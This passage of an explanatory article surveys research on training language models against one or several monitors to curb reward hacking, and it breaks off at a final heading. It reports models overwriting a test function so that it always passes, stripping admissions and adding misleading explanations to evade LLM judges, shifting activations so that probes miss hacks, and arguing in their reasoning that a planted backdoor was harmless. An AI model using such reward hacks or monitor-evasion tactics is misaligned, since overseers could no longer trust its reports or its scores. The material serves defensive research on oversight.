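# Training AI models against several monitors instead of one

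## What it means to train a model against monitors

Large language models learn many of their skills through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scoring program usually has flaws, and a model can learn to exploit them instead of doing the task. One countermeasure is a monitor, any detector that scores a model's output, reasoning or internal activations for misbehaviour. A developer can subtract the monitor's score from the reward to discourage misbehaviour, but training still rewards exploits that the monitor doesn't detect. Developers can therefore train against a bundle, a set of monitors whose scores combine into one training signal, in the hope that one monitor will catch what another misses.

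### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), repeats a short loop. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on an open-source training system, gives the formulas. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the scoring program gives each a reward. To calculate each response's advantage, the trainer subtracts the group's mean reward from the response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then updates the policy's weights to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If four responses earn 3.5, 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 1.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update uses only these numbers,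 regardless of how each response earned its reward.

Reward hacking is earning reward through a flaw in the task or the grader without doing what the developer intended. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a simple example with programming problems and Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. A response earned 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3.0 if it passed the tests. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. If the response defined its own run_tests(), that function replaced the real evaluator, and the response passed every time even if the function did nothing. The hack so earned 3.5, the same as a correct solution. Before training, the model solved about a fifth of the problems. Without a monitor, all ten training runs ended in reward hacking.

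### What a monitor reads, and how often it errs

A monitor can read three kinds of evidence. The first is the output, or finished answer, which an LLM judge (a language model prompted to rate another model's work) can score. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the judge received the prompt, the response and a general description of reward hacking, and returned a score from 0 to 10.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor can check this text for stated intentions or use it less directly. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, cut the reasoning off early, had the policy answer from the fragment, and measured how often that answer matched the final one. An early match is suspicious on their task because a policy can copy a test's expected answer before doing any work.

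Activations are the numbers the network computes internally at each token. A probe, a small classifier, can learn to recognise misbehaviour in them. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) read the activations that a coding model already produces as it writes, so their monitor did not need to run the language model again.

Most monitors give a graded score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which a response counts as flagged. Recall is the share of misbehaving responses that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable responses that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, as the coding probe of Wong and colleagues illustrates:

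| Score needed for a flag | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 13% | 0.8% |
| 0.48 | 51% | 9.6% |
| 0.29 | 88% | 39.7% |

These thresholds were chosen to give false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on the probe's validation data, which came from unrelated tasks. The two looser thresholds gave far higher false-positive rates on coding responses. The AUC summarizes performance without depending on a threshold. It is the probability that a random misbehaving response scores higher than a random acceptable one. The probe's AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

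### The training objective

With a monitor in the loop, the policy $\pi$ maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)-\lambda\,M(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response that the policy writes, $R$ the task reward and $M$ the monitor's score, either graded or simply 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ sets the price of a high score. The last term is the KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, with weight $\beta$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes its purpose as preventing reward hacking by keeping the policy close to where it began, and notes that some recent work omits it. For a bundle, $M$ becomes a function of several scores, such as their average or their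 maximum.

Even a policy that never hides anything may keep hacking if $\lambda$ is too small for the monitor's error rates. Wong and colleagues work through a monitor that is right 90% of the time, with a penalty of 3 per flag. A hack is then worth 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time at the stage when hacking spreads, and the monitor wrongly flags one in ten, so honest work is worth more, at 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. The same calculation for other monitors shows that, at this penalty, honest work earns more reward only if recall exceeds the false-positive rate by more than 0.65. The probe in the table falls short at every threshold, with a best gap of 0.48. Doubling the penalty halves the required gap to about 0.33, which the two looser thresholds meet, provided that the policy's hacks stay as easy to detect as they were at the start.

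### Behaving well or hiding

They may not stay that way. In the coding task, with a penalty of 3 per flag, a correct solution earns 3.5 and an openly visible hack earns 0.5. A hack that the monitor misses also earns 3.5, so the update strengthens it as much as the correct solution. On a problem that the policy cannot solve, the missed hack is the only response with a high reward, so it gets all the reinforcement.

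A falling penalty is therefore ambiguous. Zhou and Tao trained a model to write short programs against one visible test, and used hidden tests, which played no part in the reward, to detect programs that merely hard-coded the visible answer. Six runs penalised early commitment to an answer, using two versions of the monitor with three random seeds each. At the end, the median monitor score was zero in all six, but 9–16% of responses were hacks in three runs and 88–94% were in the other three. In one of the heavily hacking runs, all 128 sampled responses opened with a bland sentence about reading the test cases carefully, and such openings pushed the hard-coded answer past the point where the monitor cut the text. The penalty compared each response only with others in its group, which made a score of zero easy to reach, and six runs are too few to show how often this happens. They do show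 that the same monitor score can accompany either low or high rates of hacking, which only the hidden tests distinguished.

Evasion means that misbehaviour continues while a monitor's score for it falls. Jiang and colleagues produced a clear example by penalising a policy with a classifier based on word frequencies. Their prompt permitted shortcuts, so it is unsurprising that the policy took them. By step 240, the classifier scored 339 of 344 shortcuts below 0.5, most of them no longer contained code comments, and cheating had risen back to 46% of the passing responses.

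A monitor degrades when it loses its ability to tell misbehaviour from good behaviour, which can happen without any attempt to hide misbehaviour. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning, including fine-tuning for safety, made existing probes less accurate even though the training didn't target them. Probes retrained on the updated model recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information was still in the activations but encoded differently.

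Obfuscation is a change the model learns that hides its hacks from the monitor. When Wong and colleagues trained against an LLM judge, 29% of hacks included an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs, and 21% printed neatly labelled test cases, also up from 5%. These additions make a replaced evaluator look like ordinary test code. Each correlated only weakly with lower judge accuracy (about −0.03), so no single trick explains the judge's failure.

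For monitors that read activations, a replay test helps to distinguish degraded monitoring from a change in what the policy writes. The developer runs old, labelled hacks through the newly trained policy and checks whether the unchanged monitor still flags them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, did this after two kinds of training. When the monitor's score had entered the training loss directly, the monitors stopped flagging known hacks. When the score had only adjusted the reward, their main monitor still caught nearly all of them. Even when a monitor stops flagging bad outputs, its scores may still distinguish them from good ones. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the scores of harmful and harmless responses fell together until the harmful ones were below the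 fixed threshold, but the two groups stayed separable. The replay test is useless for an LLM judge that reads only text, since the same text would get the same score as before.

### Two hypotheses about bundles

Adding monitors shrinks the set of hacks that escape all of them, but the effect of training on the remaining hacks is disputed. One hypothesis is that hiding from several monitors at once is harder than behaving well, so the policy learns to behave well. Another is that some misbehaviour persists and shifts to forms that none of the monitors detect.

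One reason for hope is that tricks that work on one monitor can expose the policy to another. The online essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, which leans towards training on strong and diverse monitors, cites an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to plant backdoors in code without detection. Against a monitor that saw only the output, the model used its reasoning to design subtler backdoors. Against a monitor that saw the reasoning and output together, it used its reasoning to argue that the backdoor was harmless. Against both monitors, it could no longer use reasoning to improve its success rate without alerting the reasoning monitor. This is evidence that evading both monitors is harder, but weaker evidence that a policy would turn to honest work instead, because the experiment trained the model to plant backdoors.

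The pessimistic view is that training selects for hacks that escape every monitor. If two monitors each miss 20% of hacks, 4% escape both when the misses are independent, and 20% do when the monitors miss the same hacks. Neither figure predicts how the policy will behave after training, because the hacks that escape keep their full reward and become more common while the others disappear. Training also gives the policy many chances to produce such a hack. In one run on the coding task, Wong and colleagues drew 256 responses at each of 400 steps, or 102,400 in all, so a concealed hack that occurs once in 10,000 responses would appear about ten times even without reinforcement.

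But those ten hacks have to share something that the policy can repeat. A monitor that errs at random gives the policy no pattern to learn, and Wong and colleagues found that simulated monitors of this kind did at least as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy. A bundle can therefore have a blind spot that the policy never finds during training. Much also depends on how hard it is to solve the problem honestly. With easier problems and no monitor, 60% of Wong and colleagues' runs ended in hacking instead of 100%. Neither hypothesis is likely to hold for every bundle and task.

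### Four kinds of bundle

"Several monitors" can mean four quite different things, and evidence about one kind often gets cited for another.

Copies of one monitor, such as five probes that differ only in their random starting weights, share a design and a purpose. Averaging their outputs removes noise particular to each copy, but not mistakes that come from the common design or training data. Wong and colleagues ran their judges at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model pick its most probable answer. This leaves little or no noise to remove, so asking the same judge five times would add almost nothing.

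A bundle can also include different monitors that read the same evidence, such as judges from several companies that all read the final response. Wong and colleagues tested how much such judges' failures overlap. On three runs trained against one judge, Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three judges not used in training, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, fell by 34%, 33% and 30% on the same runs, so most of the evasion carried over to models from other developers. All four judges used the same prompt, and the researchers caution that stronger judges or better prompts might change the result.

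A shortcut can leave evidence in both a model's activations and the files it produces. Jiang and colleagues added a classifier based on features of the final files to their activation monitors. The file classifier did slightly better when the policy could edit the tests, and the activation monitor did better when the policy could not. The summed score caught 99% of shortcuts at a false-positive rate of 1%, but this was measured on a fixed collection of responses, with no policy trained against the sum. Their experiment with the word-frequency penalty did train a policy against a monitor. While the policy was evading the word-frequency classifier, an activation monitor still flagged 96% of the shortcuts. Evasion of the text monitor did not carry over to the activation monitor in this experiment, but the policy was not trained against the activation monitor.

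When monitors measure different properties, a policy can raise its total reward by improving one score at the expense of another. In another of Wong and colleagues' tasks, Qwen3-4B wrote short biographies, and the reward added up the number of factual claims, the share of them that Wikipedia supported, and a judge's rating of quality. When the researchers doubled the weight on the number of claims, the score for detail rose from 0.30 before training to 0.96 afterwards, while the score for correctness fell from 0.23 to 0.11. The correctness check detected the loss of accuracy, but the policy gained more from the added detail than it lost, so the fault lay in how the reward balanced its components. A fact checker and a judge of style can rate the same response differently and both be right, but if two detectors of the same hack give different results for a response, at least one of them is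 wrong.

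## What happens when a model is trained against one monitor

Using several monitors is worthwhile only if they work better than the best single monitor, so a developer first needs to know how well one monitor works. The most detailed evidence comes from Wong and colleagues, who compared monitors, penalties and task difficulties across 670 training runs. One monitor mostly failed to stop reward hacking when applied in the obvious way, but sometimes succeeded with better design.

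### The experiment

The policy was always Qwen3-4B with its written reasoning switched off, so a monitor could read only the answer or the activations. The researchers ran each set-up ten times with different random seeds, which changed the order of the training data. Besides the coding and biography tasks, they built a medical one. The policy answered patients' questions, each followed by a leading question that suggested a diagnosis, and half of the suggestions were wrong. The policy received a reward of 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. The hack in this task was sycophancy, which spread even though correct answers received a higher reward. In the biography task, the hack was inventing facts.

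The results are easier to interpret against three reference points: the model before training, the model after training on a version of the task without the loophole, and the model after training with the loophole and no monitor. With an ideal monitor, training with the loophole would give the same result as training without it. On the coding task, a run counted as hacking if hacks came to outnumber correct solutions, or if correct solutions fell below half their initial rate.

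Neither of the two standard monitors had information about the specific loophole. The researchers trained the coding probe on datasets on deception, sycophancy and deliberate underperformance. The prompt for the judge, Qwen3 235B, described the evaluator but not its flaw. The one exception is that the researchers used labelled responses to the coding task to set the judge's threshold. Withholding information about the loophole makes the test fair, because a developer who knew about a loophole would normally close it.

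The design trades some realism for control. The policy is small, and the researchers planted each loophole themselves, which let them label every response automatically. Hacks in commercial training are more varied and harder to label, and a larger policy might disguise its hacks better.

### A plain penalty mostly failed

With a penalty of 3 for each flag, most coding runs still ended in hacking, whether the monitor was the probe or the judge. When tested with the loophole disabled, models trained against the judge solved 12.7% of the problems, slightly more than the untrained model, and those trained against the probe solved slightly fewer than the untrained model. Both groups solved far fewer than models trained without the loophole, so the policy had learned almost nothing about programming from the monitored runs.

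Earlier studies had found similar failures with other monitors. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised policies using a monitor that read their reasoning. According to Zhou and Tao, such a penalty can suppress visible evidence of misbehaviour faster than the misbehaviour itself. In *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), Taufeeque and colleagues tested activation monitors under many combinations of settings, and some policies became honest while others obfuscated. Zhou and Tao report that hacking and evasion were common there when the KL penalty was weak, and that policies became honest when both the KL penalty and the monitor's penalty were high enough. Training against one monitor can therefore work, at least under some conditions.

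### What the penalty has to outweigh

Simple arithmetic explains part of the failure. The earlier comparison of the rewards for hacking and honest work used the policy's average solve rate. But GRPO compares responses to the same problem, so the solve rate on each problem matters more than the average.

Let $p$ be the chance that an honest attempt solves the problem, $\lambda$ the penalty per flag, $T$ the monitor's recall and $F$ its false-positive rate. An honest attempt earns $0.5 + 3p - \lambda F$ on average and a hack earns $3.5 - \lambda T$. Honest work therefore earns more when

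$$\lambda\,(T-F) > 3\,(1-p).$$

The left side is the extra penalty for a hack. The right side is the extra task reward for a hack, which always passes, while an honest attempt passes only some of the time. At a penalty of 3, honest work earns more reward than hacking only on problems where the solve rate $p$ exceeds $1-(T-F)$. For a monitor that is right 90% of the time, this threshold is 20%, so hacking is still the better strategy on the hardest problems. The table applies the same calculation to other monitors, using the real monitors' error rates before training.

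| Monitor | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt, if 35% succeed | Solve rate above which honest work earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 0.80 | 1.25 | 20% |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 1.40 | 0.65 | 60% |
| Random errors, 50% accurate | 2.00 | 0.05 | none |
| Qwen3 235B judge | 1.48 | 1.45 | 36% |
| Coding probe | 1.97 | 1.26 | 59% |

The judge starts almost exactly at the break-even point, so a small loss of recall makes hacking the better strategy on average. The probe starts well short of it.

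The difference $T-F$ is known as Youden's index. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed GRPO when a checker with random errors supplies the whole reward. They found that the policy improves if the index is positive, though more slowly than with a perfect checker. The average update vanishes when the index is zero, and the policy gets worse when it is negative. Their experiments with a small model on Python problems showed the predicted reversal at zero. A monitor that penalises hacks needs an index above a threshold greater than zero, which depends on the penalty and the difficulty of the problem, because the task reward already favours the hack.

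### Why random errors give the policy nothing to learn

The simulated monitors in the table used the true labels with some flipped at random. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, both the 70% and the 90% versions had the advantage over real monitors mentioned earlier. The arithmetic doesn't predict this for the 70% version, because its index before training was 0.40, about the same as the probe's 0.41 and well below the judge's 0.64.

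A real monitor becomes less accurate during training because the policy is training against it, whereas a monitor with random errors stays as accurate as it was. Suppose the policy can write a hack plainly or with a disguise. A monitor with random errors and 90% recall flags both versions equally often, so each gets an average reward of 0.8. Training reinforces the hacks that escape by luck and suppresses others with the same features that get flagged. Over many thousands of responses these effects cancel, and neither version gains an advantage. Now suppose a real judge flags 90% of plain hacks but only 20% of disguised ones. The plain version still averages 0.8, but the disguised one averages 2.9. Training therefore makes the disguise more common, which lowers the judge's overall recall towards 20%.

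Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They call an error random if, once the true verdict is fixed, it is independent of the prompt and the response, and systematic if it depends on them. They trained small models on sums with decimals and inserted faults into an otherwise perfect checker. Flipping 20% or 50% of the verdicts on wrong answers, or on right ones, mostly delayed learning. When the checker systematically rejected correct answers in one format, the model stopped using that format and then caught up.

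Systematically accepting wrong answers, which corresponds to a monitor missing a hack, did far more harm. With a checker that accepted near misses, almost every response earned a reward by about step 50, and learning stalled. Other versions accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% with one word and collapsed to 0.6% with another, compared with 85.6% under the perfect checker. The initial error rate did not predict the outcome, because a fault that almost never occurs at the start can become universal once the policy finds it. The policy did not exploit a fault that was rewarded only half of the time. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, attribute this to the low advantage of triggering it. It may therefore be enough to make a loophole too unreliable to be worth using, without closing it completely.

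Random errors still harm training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics test with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, against 76% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although Youden's index was still 0.4. Developers also cannot buy or build a simulated monitor, since making one requires the true labels. A simulated monitor is still useful as a baseline for measuring how much of a real monitor's failure comes from errors that the policy can learn.

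### How the probe and the judge lost accuracy

A policy can get a hack past a probe in two ways. It can write the kinds of hacks that the probe already missed before training, which Wong and colleagues call semantic evasion. Or it can change its internal activations so that the same text gets a lower score, which they call representation evasion. To separate the two, they ran the new responses through both the original model and the trained one. A low score on the original model's activations indicates semantic evasion. The difference between the two scores, called representation drift, indicates representation evasion.

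In the runs penalised by the probe, semantic evasion came first. Drift followed only after hacking had become common, and averaged −0.24 on the probe's scale of 0 to 1. It was concentrated at the layer the probe read, with some at a nearby layer and none at an early one. The probe affected the policy only by lowering its reward, so drift can occur without training directly on the probe's internal calculations.

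Practice at hacking might explain the drift instead, since a model that has produced thousands of hacks may come to represent hacking differently with or without a monitor. The drift is concentrated at one layer, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. The researchers had chosen the layer where the probe worked best, and a general change in how the model represents deception could also be most visible there. Stronger evidence that training against the monitor causes drift comes from a run in which the policy never hacked, and which would have looked like a complete success to a developer who checked only the policy's behaviour. The probe had a low threshold and initially flagged about 60% of the responses, all of them wrongly. By step 400 it flagged almost none. When the researchers then gave the trained model a stored set of hacks, the probe caught 48% of them, down from 89%. Because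 the policy never hacked during the run, the most likely cause is the penalty on acceptable responses.

The judge read only text, so only the writing could change. The loss of comments admitting flaws seems to have mattered more than the added explanations and labelled test cases described earlier. In unmonitored runs, 42% of hacks contained a comment admitting that the code was broken, incomplete or inefficient, compared with 6% in runs trained against the judge. The judge caught hacks with such comments more often. The correlation was modest, at 0.17, but it was the strongest of any trait the researchers measured. Responses from the same run are not independent, but the result suggests that much of the judge's initial accuracy came from these admissions, which training easily removes.

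The three judges not used in training lost somewhat less accuracy on the same responses. But the comparison used only three seeds, and the 95% interval for GLM 5.1's accuracy loss runs from 12% to 48%, so the experiment doesn't establish that this difference is real.

### Testing a monitor before training can mislead

A developer would normally choose a monitor by testing it on a fixed set of labelled responses. On such a test, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 each caught 67% of hacks, with similar false-positive rates of 3.5% and 4.2%, respectively. But when each was used as a penalty in training, the policies trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, while those trained against Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%. Wong and colleagues found that judges with higher general capability tended to lose less accuracy during training and allow less hacking, though they compared only four judges and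 call for more testing.

Letting the judge reason before scoring had no consistent effect, as Qwen3 235B improved and GLM 5.1 got worse. With reasoning, GLM 5.1 seemed more easily misled by comments that justified replacing the tests. Reasoning gives a judge more chance to work out what the code does, but a false explanation may also have more influence on the verdict.

The test can also differ from training in more ordinary ways. Zhou and Tao had a probe that passed their preliminary test but gave scores near zero from the first recorded training step. The test had read the activations at the end of the code, while the training program read them after an extra question about honesty. All three runs with that probe ended in hacking.

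Training data from the task made probes much better. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on responses from three unmonitored runs that had ended in hacking. When they repeated those runs with the new probe as a penalty, hacking never broke out and the average drift was zero. On seven new seeds, which differed mainly in the order of the training data, the probe still suppressed hacking, but drift averaged −0.32, at least as much as with the original probe. If a probe has to match its training run that closely to avoid drift, a developer would have to do every run twice, which is rarely affordable at commercial scale. A probe that suppresses the hack but drifts is cheaper, and may be good enough if nobody needs to rely on the probe afterwards.

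### Stronger penalties and dropped responses

The inequality above suggests that raising the penalty would be an easy remedy. With the judge's initial error rates, a penalty of 6 would make honest work the better choice at every solve rate. Wong and colleagues tested penalties of half, equal to and double the reward for a correct solution, and different thresholds. They also compared a fixed penalty per flag with a progressive one that grows with the monitor's score. To put these on one scale, they divided the average penalty in the first 20 steps by the average of the remaining reward.

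Runs where the penalty made up more of the reward were less likely to end in hacking, with a correlation of −0.65. Among the probe runs, those with larger penalties also showed more representation drift, with a weaker correlation of −0.24. Under light penalties, the policy hacked without evading the monitor and only occasionally lost some reward.

Heavy penalties caused a different problem. With a progressive penalty at double weight, 40% of the runs collapsed into making no serious attempt at the task. In one typical case, almost everything the monitor flagged was a false positive. Most honest attempts at a hard problem fail, and if the monitor also penalises them, an empty or trivial answer that escapes the penalty gets the best reward in its group, so training reinforces it. These runs had the largest drift, averaging −0.62. The researchers count them as hacking the monitor, which seems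 right, since the policy earned its reward by avoiding flags rather than doing the task.

Another option is to drop flagged responses from the update instead of penalising them. A dropped response doesn't change the weights, so training never steers directly away from the activations that set off the probe. Dropping eliminated drift with probes, but hacks that the probe missed still earned the full reward, so semantic evasion continued. Dropping gave no benefit with judges.

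Dropping can fail even with perfect labels. When Wong and colleagues removed every true hack from the update, four of ten runs still ended in hacking. They counted a response as a hack only if it replaced the tests and failed to solve the problem, so responses that replaced the tests but also contained a correct solution stayed in and earned the full reward. This reinforced replacing tests, and the behavior spread to problems that the policy couldn't solve. A penalty would have discouraged hacking on those problems, whereas dropping only withheld the reward. It therefore makes sense to combine dropping with a low threshold, so that failed and harmless attempts at the hack are also removed from training.

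### Easier problems

Training on easier problems reduced hacking with or without a monitor. Wong and colleagues built three training sets of equal size, on which the untrained model solved 20%, 38% and 49% of problems. On the easiest set, hacking began about 70 steps later than on the hardest, and fewer runs ended up hacking. Even the runs that hacked scored about 4 points higher on the test problems afterwards. Doubling training to 800 steps barely changed the results, so the easier problems prevented some hacking rather than just delaying it.

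The GRPO formula shows one reason this would work. In a group of 16 responses where one is an undetected hack and the other 15 fail, the hack's advantage is 3.9. If eight of the others solve the problem honestly, the hack's advantage drops to 0.9, and each of the eight honest solutions gets the same advantage. A hack is therefore reinforced most when no honest response succeeds. A monitor adds a second benefit, because the policy solves more of the problems often enough for honest work to earn more reward than hacking. However, the policy may learn less from a training set it can already half solve.

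### The same lessons in two other tasks

Wong and colleagues tested these findings on the medical and biography tasks to check that they were not specific to one coding loophole. They lowered the monitors' thresholds and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. They also switched to a more capable judge, and dropped the responses that the probes flagged instead of penalising them.

| Task and monitor | Plain version | Improved version, compared with no monitor |
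|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | No reduction in hacking | Hacking down 22.4 points, performance down 1.2 |
| Medical, judge | Some reduction | Hacking down 23.2 points, no loss of performance |
| Biography, probe | No reduction | Hacking down 9 points |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | Hacking down 86.2 points, to almost none |

Both improved medical monitors reduced sycophancy to the level seen in training without the loophole, even though the probe was a poor detector, with an AUC of 0.65. At its new threshold, the probe caught 75% of the hacks but also flagged 48% of acceptable responses. A monitor that discards almost half of the good responses can apparently still be useful if it discards a larger share of the bad ones. Penalizing flagged responses instead of discarding them would be much riskier, given the collapses on the coding task.

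The biography probe improved much less. It had caught about 68% of hacks in the preliminary data, but only about 30% of those that emerged in training. Dropping responses and using easier prompts even made its results slightly worse, so the recommendations don't always help. The biography judge was the clearest success, but it needed both the lower threshold and the more capable model. Suppressing the invented facts only partly restored accuracy. Wikipedia supported 32% of the claims in the resulting biographies, compared with 11% without a monitor and 49% after training without the loophole.

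In an earlier abstract of the paper, for the machine learning conference ICML, Wong and colleagues reported that better design reduced hacking in these two tasks from 70–100% to 0%. In the November 2026 version, they say only that some of the interventions reduced it to its level before training, which fits the mixed results in the table better.

### When one monitor is enough

Jiang and colleagues obtained much better results with a single activation monitor. They trained Qwen3-8B on coding problems with a prompt that permitted shortcuts. A strong penalty reduced the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%. Honest passing solutions rose from 5–8% of all attempts to 27–32%, so the policy had not simply stopped producing answers. Results were similar with Qwen3-14B.

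Three features of the experiment may explain the difference. The monitor was trained on more than 26,000 labelled shortcuts by the same model on the same kind of problem, including failed attempts, which avoids the gap that undermined dropping with perfect labels. It was also very accurate, with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 when comparing responses to the same problem. Finally, the penalty could be up to ten times the reward for passing. A penalty that large would probably have ruined the coding runs of Wong and colleagues, where false positives caused the collapse, but an accurate monitor rarely penalises honest work.

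Lower penalties again showed a threshold effect. When the maximum penalty equalled the reward for passing, 30% of passing solutions still cheated after 120 steps. At half that penalty, 81% did, almost the same as with no monitor. With the strong penalty, only 3% cheated even when the KL penalty was very weak. That differs from the pattern in *The Obfuscation Atlas* and suggests that an accurate enough monitor can work without the KL term, at least for the 120 steps of that comparison.

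A monitor could also resist evasion without reading activations. The policy evaded a classifier based on word frequencies, as described earlier, but not one based on the structure of the code and the expected values that appeared in it. After 240 steps with the second classifier as the penalty, only 1.2% of passing solutions cheated. The policy can easily reword a solution that cheats, but to remove every structural sign of a hard-coded answer, it may have to write a real solution.

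A second monitor therefore adds little when the developer can already label many examples of the hack. But the first monitor's accuracy may not carry over to a new task. On a different set of coding problems, the version that did best in the original tests had an AUC of only 0.63, while another version trained on the same data reached 0.92. A developer would have had no reason to prefer the second version based on the original tests. Using several monitors helps most when the developer has no labelled examples of the hack and can't tell in advance which monitor will recognise it.

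## Choosing monitors that miss different things

A developer who can't tell in advance which monitor will recognise a hack may hope that several monitors will cover one another's gaps. In training, that hope rests on three premises:

1. The monitors miss different misbehaviour, so little escapes all of them.
2. Hiding from all of them costs the policy more than behaving well.
3. Training finds the cheaper option.

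Any of these assumptions can be false. If the monitors share a blind spot, some hacks go unpunished however many monitors there are. If honest work rarely earns a reward, even an elaborate disguise can be worthwhile. Because training changes the policy in small steps, the policy can settle on disguising hacks even where honest work would earn more reward.

### A shared blind spot

Suppose that each of three monitors misses 30% of hacks. If the misses are independent, all three miss 0.3³, or 2.7%. Now suppose that 20% of hacks lie in a blind spot common to all three, perhaps because every monitor reads only the final code and these hacks leave no trace there. Each monitor still misses 30% overall, so it must miss 12.5% of the other hacks, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. If the misses outside the blind spot are independent, the share that escapes the whole bundle is

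$$0.2+0.8\times0.125^3\approx0.202.$$

The table also includes two ways to extend the bundle, either with a fourth monitor that has the same blind spot or with a monitor that reads different evidence and misses 30% of hacks both inside and outside that blind spot.

| Monitors | Hacks that escape | Share of escaped hacks that lie in the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 67% |
| Three with the same blind spot | 20.2% | 99% |
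| Four with the same blind spot | 20.0% | 99.9% |
| Three with the same blind spot and one that reads different evidence | 6.0% | 99% |

Going from one monitor to three reduces the number of undetected hacks by a third, but adding a fourth of the same kind changes almost nothing. Nearly all the hacks that remain with three monitors are ones that none of them can detect. All three scores are low on those responses, which a developer could easily mistake for strong evidence that the responses are fine.

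The average can also look reassuring during training. On the coding task of Wong and colleagues, a hack earns 3.5 before any penalty, and the three monitors together flag 80% of hacks. With a penalty of 3 whenever any monitor flags a response, the average hack would earn 3.5 − 3 × 0.80, or 1.1. That is less than the 1.25 an honest attempt would earn on average if the monitors wrongly flagged one in ten. But a hack that all three monitors miss would earn the full 3.5, and training would reinforce it if the policy ever produced one.

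Monitors that differ at the start may also become less useful during training. Suppose a developer penalises bad outputs and relies on a separate monitor to read the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this penalty can make the reasoning less reliable as evidence. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may generalise to writing safe-looking reasoning. Second, because each token depends on the ones before it, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. This is an example of spillover, in which training against one monitor changes how well another works.

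### Where the differences can come from

Monitors can differ in their base model, their prompt, their training data and the kind of evidence they read. The easiest way to vary them is to choose base models from different companies, but those models may still make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

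Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. The fact that two models come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that they make different errors.

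In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) tested models on detecting misbehaviour rather than answering exam questions. Jha asked 24 open-weight models from nine families whether programs contained a backdoor, meaning code that passes the visible tests but fails on a hidden input. Jha measured detection with a version of the AUC that counts only thresholds with a false-positive rate of up to 10%, scaled so that guessing scores 0.05 and perfect detection scores 1. Monitors paired with a partner from another family did no better than those paired with an equally capable partner from their own family, with a difference of −0.008, well within chance. With so few monitors per family, the test could have missed a benefit smaller than about one extra backdoor caught in 128.

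Prompts mattered much more. Six prompts for the same model, Qwen3-8B, gave detection scores from 0.069 to 0.228. But the prompts differed mainly in quality. The best combination scored 0.226, about the same as the best prompt alone, so the weaker prompts caught little that the best one missed.

Training data can change what a probe detects. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, a probe trained on hacks from the coding task suppressed hacking that a probe trained on data from outside the task mostly failed to stop. This suggests training probes on different kinds of misbehaviour, not just from different random starting weights. However, each probe was used alone, so the results don't show how much either would add to the other.

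The case for using several monitors is strongest when they read different evidence. To deceive a monitor, a policy has to change what that monitor reads, and changing one kind of evidence may leave another intact. This would explain why Jiang and colleagues' activation monitor kept working while their policy evaded a text classifier. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, similarly found that attacks which won approval for fraudulent payments fooled only monitors that read the same source.

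An alternative is to show one monitor everything. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that monitors detect more when they have full access to a model's outputs. A monitor with full access can also notice contradictions, such as a plan to fix a function followed by an edit to its tests. But a persuasive false explanation can then mislead the only monitor. A bundle can include both a monitor that sees everything and one that sees only the code or the activations and is therefore harder to mislead with an explanation.

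### One strong judge or several weak ones

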